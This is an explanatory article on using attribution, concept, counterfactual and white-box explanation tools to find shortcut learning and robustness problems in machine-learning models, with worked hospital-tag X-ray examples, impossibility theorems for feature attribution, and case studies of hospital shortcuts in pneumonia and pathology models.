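# Using explanation tools to find robustness problems in AI models before release

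## What explanation tools do and why test accuracy is not enough

An explanation tool is software that shows what a machine-learning model's output depends on. To build such a model, a developer collects inputs labelled with the right answers, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Nobody writes down the rule the model learns, and nobody can simply read it from a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Explanation tools recover part of that rule. Developers use them before release to look for rules that work on their own data but will fail elsewhere.

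Developers usually check a finished model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which means examples used only for testing. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples and learned nothing general. But developers normally make the held-out set by shuffling one collection and putting part of it aside, so the held-out examples share quirks with the training examples that the data in use may lack. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes two kinds. In a subpopulation shift, the mix of answers changes, as when a model trained on data from a ward where half the patients are ill is used in a screening clinic where few are. In a mechanism shift, the inputs that go with a given answer change, as when a second hospital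 photographs the same disease with a different machine.

A robustness problem is a weakness that makes a model fail when its inputs change in ways that should not matter or that it must handle. One common cause is a shortcut, often called a "spurious feature" or "spurious signal", which predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes. Shape, position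 and even the number of white pixels would each have sorted the original pictures correctly, so testing on held-out pictures from that collection could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

Deciding what counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of judgement, because someone who understands the task has to say which features belong to it. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, proposes a measurable substitute, which treats a feature as spurious if its correlation with the right answer differs between two settings by more than a chosen tolerance. His example is a hospital tag on chest X-rays whose correlation with pneumonia is 0.8 in one hospital and 0.0 in another. A causal definition might be more satisfying, but it would require developers to know what causes what in the data, which they seldom do.

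### A model that reads only the hospital tag

Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out X-rays, half of which show disease. A small printed hospital tag appears in the corner of 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones, perhaps because the ward that treats the disease tags its films. One model predicts "diseased" whenever the tag is present and "healthy" otherwise. A second model uses only the lungs and misclassifies 5% of images, with the same error rate for diseased and healthy images, with or without the tag.

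| X-rays | Number | Errors, tag-reading model | Expected errors, lung-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with tag | 475 | 0 | about 24 |
| Diseased, no tag | 25 | 25 | about 1 |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | 0 | about 24 |
| Healthy, with tag | 25 | 25 | about 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Both models score 95%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, even though the tag-reading model gets every exception wrong (25 diseased patients without a tag and 25 healthy patients with one). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb, and that scores on held-out data measure only behaviour.

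Now both models go to a hospital that uses no tags. If half of its patients are ill too, the tag-reading model calls everyone healthy and falls to 50%, while the lung-reading model stays near 95%, provided the lungs look much the same on the new machines. By Adebayo's measure the tag is plainly spurious. Its correlation with disease is 0.9 at the first hospital and zero at the second. (Strictly the correlation is undefined where the tag never varies, but he counts such a case as zero.)

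Some shifts would not expose the flaw, however. If the new hospital stamped its films as the old one did and only the share of ill patients dropped to one in ten, the tag-reading model would still score 95%. At a hospital with no tags and one ill patient in ten, it would score 90% while missing every case. So good accuracy at a new site does not rule out the flaw either; the developer has to know which patients the model gets wrong.

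These figures are invented, but measured ones come close. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on collections in which a shortcut matched the right answer 98% of the time. One collection contained artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background, where the right answer was the brightness of the square and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. The model scored 97.5% on validation images, which had the same shortcut and which the researchers kept out of training but used to pick the best version of the model. It scored 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of square and background brightness. With microscope images of tissue, where a colour cast from each hospital's equipment went along with the diagnosis, the scores were 99.0% on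 validation images and 55.3% on the test set.

As with the tags, validation scores were high because exceptions were rare. Only four of the 200 validation images were exceptions, so a model that gets all four wrong loses just two percentage points. Accuracy dropped less when the shortcut was harder to extract from the image. A classifier for blond hair, with the person's gender as the shortcut, went from 92.0% on validation images to 72.7% on test images when the researchers gave the four groups equal weight. That is still a large drop, but its smaller size suggests that many real models will rely partly on a shortcut and partly on the proper features, which makes them harder to catch than a model that relies only on the tag.

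### What each family of tools computes

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the developer's position with an engineer who receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis and is about to be used in a hospital. The network relies on a hospital tag, but she doesn't know this. Families of explanation tools differ in what they could show her, and we will compare them using the tag-reading model for chest X-rays.

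An attribution method scores how much each part of a single input contributed to the model's output. For an X-ray, the parts are pixels, and the software usually lays their scores over the image as a heatmap. Some methods compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the output. If the model calls a tagged image diseased, the heatmap should show a bright patch over the tag and very little over the lungs. On an untagged image, the engineer may see a vague pattern that looks harmless.

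Delzer and Bender warn that heatmaps for many images can look sound while the model uses a shortcut, because not every image contains it. One remedy is to cluster the heatmaps for a whole collection, so that a person inspects a handful of groups instead of 1,000 images. When Delzer and Bender tried this, the groups were consistently accurate only for the artificial squares. With the tissue images, the clustering at one point picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images and missed the colour cast. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also presents a dataset-level test for accepting or rejecting a suspected shortcut, including cues that people cannot see.

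Concept methods measure how much an output depends on an idea that the user defines with examples. The engineer gathers X-rays with a tag and X-rays without one. The software finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates the two sets, then measures how much the "diseased" score changes with a small step in that direction. This gives a number for each pair of concept and answer. For the tag-reading model, "hospital tag" should score high and "fluid in the lung" low. If the engineer picks the tagged and untagged images at random, nearly all the tagged patients are ill and nearly all the others are well, so the direction mixes the tag with the disease. Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets from patients with the same diagnosis, which here would mean comparing 475 diseased images that have tags with the 25 that lack them. A more basic limitation is that the engineer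 has to think of the tag before she can test for it.

Other tools trace a model's error on a test image back to the training data. They estimate how much the error would change if a particular training image had been given more weight or left out, without retraining the model each time, and rank the training images by their influence. Suppose the model classifies a healthy patient as diseased, and the patient's X-ray has a tag in the corner. The top-ranked images should be X-rays of ill patients with tags, and an engineer who looks through them may notice that the tag is all they have in common with the healthy patient's X-ray.

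A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input, found by search, that would change the model's output. For a tagged X-ray, the search should return the same image with the tag removed and the lungs unchanged. The engineer doesn't need to suspect a problem beforehand, because the software finds the change, but she does need to look at the result and recognise what has changed. In a counterfactual probe, she chooses the change herself and measures its effect to test a suspicion she already has.

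When the inputs are tables of named quantities, a simpler tool is a plot of the model's output against one feature. The software sets that feature's column to the same value for every patient, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw the curve. With columns for age, sex and presence of a tag, the engineer would see flat lines for age and sex and a jump from all healthy to all diseased for the tag. Raw X-rays have no such columns, so she would first need a way to add and remove tags in the images. Averaging can also hide a feature's effect when it raises the output for some patients and lowers it for others.

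White-box tools read or change the model's internal activity, the numbers that its layers compute. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of these numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry, or "feature", corresponds to something a person can name. For example, one feature might be active whenever an X-ray carries a tag. Two newer tools are for language models. Activation oracles are trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activity, and natural-language autoencoders are trained to describe in writing the activity at a chosen point in a text.

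All three tools can show that a model represents something, but this does not establish that the model's output depends on it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave these tools to an AI system that had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

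It can also be unclear what an internal feature represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model and a toy dataset in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that is active for doctors is then also active for men, and we can't tell from the data which of the two it represents. The X-rays pose nearly the same problem. A feature that is active on the 475 images with both the tag and the disease could represent either one, and we can only use the 50 exceptions to tell which.

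### From suspicion to decision

An explanation tool used on its own therefore supplies only a hypothesis. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) splits an explanation into a hypothesis about what some component of a model does and evidence that the hypothesis accurately describes the component's behaviour. That evidence has to come from a later test that the hypothesis could have failed.

A case from Karvonen and colleagues shows how a hypothesis about a model's mistake can be proposed and then tested. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It said the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. One hypothesis was that the names misled the model, because they suggest the ends of a range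 and the arithmetic does not use them that way. The AI agent investigating the mistake renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and ran the prompt again. The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. If it had kept appearing, the hypothesis would have been wrong, however plausible it sounded.

A developer checking the X-ray model starts with explanations, preferably from more than one family. *Position* (2024) argues that one explanation is not enough to analyse a model, and that no fixed set of explanations is enough either. The choice of images matters as much as the choice of tool. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who want to confirm that a model relies on a visible tag to use images that contain the tag, and to compute attributions for the answer associated with it, here "diseased". Ranking training examples likewise requires a test image that contains the suspected feature. The same tools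 may show no problem on untagged images.

Next the developer has to state the suspicion as a claim that a test could contradict. Lee and colleagues call this requirement falsifiability, and they cite earlier criticism that heatmaps build intuitions nobody can refute. "The model looks at the corner" is too vague to test, but a test could contradict "the model will get most of the untagged diseased patients wrong" or "pasting a tag onto an untagged X-ray will change the answer to diseased".

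The developer can test the prediction about untagged patients immediately by sorting the 1,000 held-out images by tag and diagnosis and looking at the 50 exceptions. A model that reads the lungs should make two or three mistakes on these images. The tag-reading model makes 50, which is very unlikely to be chance. Having 25 exceptions of each kind makes the test more reliable. Delzer and Bender's validation sets mostly had two, and with so few a model can pass or fail by luck.

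Edited images test the prediction about pasted tags. Adebayo and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the spurious score, to verify that a model really relies on a planted signal. In the X-ray case it is

score = P(output is "diseased" after adding the tag, given an untagged image whose output was not "diseased").

The tag-reading model labels all 500 untagged images healthy and changes its answer on every one when the tag is added, so it scores 1. A model that ignores tags scores about 0. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on the signal when the score was above 0.85, and as normal when the score was below 0.1 for every answer and every signal they tested. Those cut-offs suited an experiment with clear-cut cases. A working model that uses both the tag and the lungs could score anywhere in between, so the developer must decide how much reliance is too much.

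It also helps to run the same explanations on a reference model that the developer has good reason to think lacks the suspected flaw, such as one trained on the same X-rays with the corners cropped off. A bright corner in a single heatmap is weak evidence because attribution methods sometimes highlight a tag that a model does not use, as Adebayo and colleagues found with their normal models. If both models produce the same bright corner, the tool is probably reacting to the image rather than to the model's use of the tag. Comparing the two models' spurious scores on identical images is a much better way to tell whether they differ.

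Then comes a decision to fix the model, restrict its use or release it. Cropping out the tags and retraining would be the obvious fix here, but many shortcuts have no neat border to cut along, and the general-purpose repairs are uneven. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, one method adds counterfactual images to the training data and another retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set. On the artificial squares, adding counterfactual images raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, averaged over the four groups, while retraining the last layer reached only 52.1%. On a version of the tissue images with a weaker shortcut the order reversed: retraining the last layer raised the average from 75.4% to 81.8%, and the counterfactual images left it where it was. (Retraining the last layer was at some disadvantage, since for these datasets the researchers gave it just 32 images, all of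 which the model had already trained on.)

So a repaired model needs the same tests as the original, preferably on new exceptions that were not used to choose the repair. If the repair only partly works, the developer can limit the model to hospitals where it has passed, or have a radiologist read the images on which it is weak. Release makes sense once testing has not borne out the suspicions and the remaining errors are tolerable for the intended use. But a low score for the tag shows only that the model does not rely on the tag. All of these steps would miss reliance on a scanner type or a colour cast that nobody thought to suspect.

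Evidence on how well this procedure works comes from several sources. Mathematicians have proved limits on what some explanations can establish. Experimenters have compared models group by group, planted flaws in them, edited their inputs and tested extreme cases. Studies of the tools' users, case reports from real systems and audits of language models show what happens under less controlled conditions.

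## What mathematics says explanations can and cannot prove

How an attribution method computes its scores determines whether you can conclude from a high score that the model will react if that part of the input changes, or from a score of zero that it won't.

### How two methods divide up an output

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called Integrated Gradients. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, a neutral reference such as an all-black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and computes the gradient at points along the way, meaning how fast the model's output F changes as each part of the input changes. The score for part i is

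IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, the score is the distance that part i has moved, multiplied by the average slope of the output along the path.

The first factor can hide shortcuts. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, that factor is zero, and so is the pixel's score, no matter how the model uses the pixel. With a black baseline, a black bar across an image gets a score of zero, even if the model uses only that bar. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that the baseline can also reverse a score's sign. If F(t) = t and the input is 0.5, the score is 0.5 with a baseline of 0 and −0.5 with a baseline of 1.

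SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, adapts a formula from game theory. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) defines a feature's SHAP score as its average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of features. One way to compute it is to reveal the features one at a time, record how far the expected output moves when feature i appears, and average over every possible order:

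φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The usual version of SHAP fills in the unknown features with values drawn at random from other examples. A conditional version uses values that tend to occur with the known ones.

Suppose the tag-reading model's data have two columns, one for the tag and one for lung disease, and consider a patient who has both. Half of the 1,000 patients have tags, so the expected output with nothing revealed is 0.5. The usual version correctly gives the tag 0.5 and the lungs 0. In the conditional version, revealing the diseased lungs first raises the expected output to 0.95, because 95% of diseased patients have tags. The tag then scores 0.275 and the lungs 0.225, although the model never uses the lungs. The two versions are guaranteed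 to agree only when the features are independent, and a shortcut by definition is not independent of the features that belong to the task.

Integrated Gradients and standard SHAP share two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline (for SHAP, minus its average output). According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Linearity means that if one model's output is a weighted average of other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted average of their scores.

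Completeness does guarantee a correct answer to one question: how much does erasing the tag change the model's output? If the baseline is the same X-ray with the tag erased, the scores over the tag's pixels add up to exactly that change. But the developer could get the same number without an attribution method by running the model on both images.

### Opposite behaviour, identical scores

A feature's score may not show whether a small change in that feature would change the output. Suppose a model F has a single input t, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at F(1) − F(0).

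| Model | Score | Output at t = 1 | Output at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(2t, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| min(t, 1 − t) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function min(2t, 1) reaches 1 halfway along the path and then stays flat, so it scores 1 even though a small change at the input has no effect. The function min(t, 1 − t) rises to 0.5 and falls back to 0. Its slope is +1 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second, so its average slope, and therefore its score, is 0 even though the function is steep at the input. From the score alone, a developer cannot tell min(2t, 1) from t, which also scores 1, or min(t, 1 − t) from a model that ignores its input, which also scores 0.

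The same problem arises in models with many features. If a network ignores small changes in feature j, we can add to its output a function of feature j alone that is zero at the input and at the baseline but steep near the input. By linearity, the new scores are the old scores plus those of the added function. The added function gives the other features a score of zero because it ignores them, so by completeness feature j's score is also zero. The new network therefore has the same explanation as the old one, even though it reacts to small changes in feature j.

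*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on hypothesis tests that use attribution scores. In the test, a developer has to decide whether a model's output stays the same while feature j moves within a given distance of its present value, or changes by more than a set amount. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule she applies to the scores can guarantee that the fraction it catches of models whose output changes and the fraction it clears of models whose output doesn't will add up to more than 1. She could reach the same total without the scores by answering "changes" at random with probability p, which would catch a fraction p of the first group and clear a fraction 1 − p of the second.

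The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that bend near the input and compensate elsewhere. Functions with straight segments and corners, like those in the table, meet this condition, and neural networks easily do too. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, leaving room for the function to compensate there. Similar results hold for determining whether a model ignores a feature over some range, and for recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better decision.

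Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. They recommend stating the question precisely, then querying the model directly by varying the feature over the range of interest and recording the outputs. This can be slow. If a question about a few pixels took, say, 20,000 evaluations, hardware that classifies 1,000 images a second would need 20 seconds for one X-ray and more than five hours for 1,000 X-rays.

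The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that there are models for which the scores fail, but not how often training produces one. The paper also has an average-case result, but any average depends on which models one counts as likely, so the experiments are better evidence of how often the scores fail in practice. Linear models are exempt because a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the developer can work back to the weight. The theorem also does not cover conditional SHAP or the plain gradient at the input. The gradient answers the question correctly when the change is small enough.

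The plain gradient, by contrast, can miss the effect of removing a feature. For min(2t, 1), the gradient is zero at the input, although removing the feature would change the output from 1 to 0. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag usually wants to know the effect of removing it, and a complete method with a well-chosen baseline is better for this than the gradient. So the theorem is less damaging to the search for shortcuts than "no better than guessing" suggests, as long as nobody uses the scores to predict the effect of small changes.

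### Replies and later theorems

*InstaSHAP* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that a SHAP value at one point is a height, so it was a mistake to expect a slope from it. Its example is the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), where the SHAP value of x₁ is 0 at x₁ = 1/4 although the function depends on x₁. SHAP values computed at every setting of x₁ form a curve, and the slope is easy to read from it. A curve of this kind would also expose min(t, 1 − t). This seems right as an account of what SHAP measures, but a developer has to query the model many times to draw the curve, so in practice this approach is close to the remedy the paper was responding to.

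According to *InstaSHAP*, the main limit of SHAP is interaction between features, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. SHAP's curves can fully describe a model only if it has no interactions. On a dataset of hourly bicycle hire, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, a model without interactions had an error of 17.4%, compared with 6.59% for an ordinary neural network.

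Interactions can also hide a feature completely. *Null importance* (2026) shows that a SHAP value of zero does not imply zero contribution, because contributions can cancel. Suppose a model answers "diseased" when an X-ray has either a tag or a shadow on the lung, but not both. For an image with both and a baseline with neither, revealing the tag first raises the output from 0 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. The tag and the shadow therefore both score zero, although removing either one would change the diagnosis.

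Even scores collected over many examples can fail to reveal that a model uses a feature, depending on which examples are scored. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function on a ring-shaped cloud of data whose output depends on a feature that scores zero at every point of the cloud. SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the function's values there can hide the dependence. They also proved that if the developer shuffles each column of the data table separately before computing scores, a score of zero at every combination the shuffling can produce shows that the model ignores the feature, and a small average score shows that dropping the feature would change little. The guarantee for small averages extends to KernelSHAP, the most common approximation. In the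 X-ray table, shuffling would give about 250 untagged patients with disease where there were 25. With raw pixels, shuffling would mostly produce noise, so a small average score would guarantee little about the model's behavior on real X-rays.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) avoids the theorem another way, by dropping completeness. It keeps linearity and builds its scores from very simple functions whose explanation is not in doubt. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, but researchers still have to show that the method works.

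A broader result suggests that changing the formula will not be enough. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of all models that would give the observed output on one input with the subset that would also give the observed explanation. It calls the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random labels. If all we know is that the model is differentiable, gradients and counterfactual explanations are not informative, because the model can have tiny, steep wiggles at the input that are unrelated to its behaviour anywhere else. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted size.

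The same explanations become informative once the developer can guarantee a further property of the model, such as a limit on how fast its output changes or on the depth of the tree. Showing that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood, not just at one point, also helps. Günther and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of counterfactual explanation. If a search provably returns the nearest input with a different answer, every closer input must keep the original answer. Practical software usually searches locally and returns some nearby input with a different answer, which gives no such guarantee. A developer who relies on the objection that "all differentiable functions" is a far larger class than training ever produces needs to say what the smaller class is, which is hard for a large network.

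Information theory supports a similar conclusion. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that any explanation of a random-like function must contain substantial error if it is much simpler than the function, while simple functions have exact explanations that are equally simple. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) reports misleading SHAP scores even in models with a bounded rate of change, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews further cases. An explanation can narrow down what the model might be and still mislead someone who takes the scores at face value.

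*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking by importance can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. If equally good training runs can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders, no fixed ranking can match both models. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the proof. In 68% of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable under retraining.

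In the X-ray data, the tag and the disease have a correlation of 0.9, so one training run might produce a model that relies on the tag and the next a model that relies on the lungs. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more models and reporting ties. Averaging suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but a hospital will run one particular model and has to know what that model uses. Because retraining can change what a model relies on, a developer can't treat explanations of the old model as evidence about the retrained one.

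Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many such criticisms but treats them mostly as guidance for research, and objects to "explainability perfectionism" in applied work. That position is reasonable when explanations are used to suggest possible problems. A heatmap that sometimes points to a real shortcut is worth having if the follow-up test takes little effort, and experiments with planted flaws can measure how often it does so. But a heatmap with nothing suspicious in it does not show that the model is free of problems.

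### What a clean run of tests proves

Direct tests have a limit that is easier to state. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

upper bound ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000. A bound of 1% means that a model with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero, and it does not mean that the rate is below 1% with 95% probability.

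The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tag matched the diagnosis for all but one in 1,000 patients at a hospital, the tag-reading model would fail on 0.1% of X-rays there and have a 74% chance of passing all 300 random tests. If it passed, the developer would correctly report a failure rate of at most 1% for that hospital. But at a hospital without tags, the same model would miss every patient with the disease.

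Tests also have to be independent. Three hundred X-rays from 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 from different patients, and 300 edited copies of one X-ray mainly show how the model treats that X-ray. For a subgroup, n is the number of tests in the subgroup. A model that correctly diagnosed all 25 untagged patients with the disease could still have a failure rate of up to about 11% on such patients. The approximation gives 12% because it is slightly too high for small n.

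Repeated attempts at a repair weaken the evidence further. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 1% of inputs, and runs 300 fresh tests on each. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 300, but the chance that at least one version does is about 63%. If she picks a version because it passed, she needs to run new tests on it before she can apply the bound.

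## Comparing models and subgroups on held-out data

Test results apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the test data, so how a developer splits her data determines which flaws held-out accuracy can reveal.

### What each kind of split can reveal

A random split can fail to catch even memorisation when several items come from the same person. Suppose every patient in a collection has five X-rays and the developer holds out 20% of the images at random. The chance that a given held-out image has no other image of the same patient in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A network that recognises a patient by a pacemaker or the shape of the ribs can then repeat that patient's diagnosis without reading the lungs and still score well on the test.

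Leakage occurs when the training process has access to information about the held-out answers that the model won't have in use. Splitting by patient, or by user for a product such as a spam filter, prevents the leakage that occurs when the same person's data appears in both sets. Other forms remain however the data is split. If hospital records include a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis, the model can infer the diagnosis from the drug in both sets. The developer has to check what information will be available when the model makes its prediction.

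| Split | What it can reveal | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Memorised items | Recognition of people who are in both sets, and shared shortcuts |
| By patient or user | Recognition of individual people | Shortcuts common to the whole hospital or product |
| By site | Reliance on one site's equipment or habits | Shortcuts common to all the sites |
| By time | Reliance on something that has since changed | Shortcuts that have stayed the same |
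| By subgroup | Weakness in a group the developer has named | Weakness in groups nobody has named |

When the training and held-out sets share a shortcut, such as the hospital tag, a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score may pick the one that uses the shortcut most.

### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared these kinds of test on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient and kept the Indiana images as an external test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing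 gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If we draw one patient with pneumonia and one without from the pooled data, about 73% of the time the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, the AUC was 0.861.

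Another network, trained only to recognise the hospital, correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. To find out whether pneumonia models would use this information, the researchers built five collections of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

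| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the best internal score scored worst in Indiana, and the model with the worst internal score scored best there. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so these scores are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for the best and worst overlap. But the gap between internal and external scores was statistically significant for all four unbalanced collections and absent for the balanced one, as we would expect if the models were using the hospital as a shortcut.

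Heatmaps helped explain how a network could recognise the hospital. They highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because it was only the most visible of many cues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

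Testing at a new hospital has limits too. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### Hospital shortcuts in recent models

Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. Many tools for diagnosing disease from tissue images now build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge unlabelled collections. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of these models and found that all were sensitive to technical differences between hospitals, such as staining and scanning. It used a robustness index that compares how strongly a model's internal representation reflects biology with how strongly it reflects the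 hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust.

Earlier, De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, had traced classification errors to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. This is stronger evidence than showing that a model's representation encodes which hospital an image came from, because it links the hospital to particular mistakes. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the index for every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, bringing scores towards about 0.9.

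Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, devised a more direct test of whether networks pick up a hospital shortcut. They trained a network to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on images from two hospitals. On images from a third source, Asterand, it misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinomas (19%). They then added only Asterand's squamous cell images to the training data. Errors on Asterand's adenocarcinomas rose to 198 of 256 (77%), while errors on its squamous cell cancers fell from 149 of 257 to 2. The network appeared to have learned to associate Asterand images with squamous cell cancer.

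Those figures come from one run. Averaged over five runs, the error rate on the cancer type left out of Asterand's training images rose from 10% to 57% for one type and from 63% to 70% for the other. Adding only one cancer type also makes that type more common in training, which could account for part of the change. The researchers created the correlation deliberately, so the experiment measures how readily a network learns a hospital shortcut when one is available, not how much a model trained on balanced data relies on one.

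A lower score at a new site can have causes other than a shortcut. In *NeuroPlast*, a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases, but it called about 41% of healthy patients ill. With an AUC of 0.949, the model still ranked patients well, so it may mainly need a different cut-off between "healthy" and "ill".

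In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, a model trained on records from one Boston hospital performed about as well at a second hospital as in internal tests. Results were significantly worse when the model was trained at the second hospital and tested at the first, so good transfer in one direction does not guarantee good transfer in the other.

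### Models that differ only in their random seed

Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. A developer who changes only the seed and retrains gets a different network, usually with almost the same held-out accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

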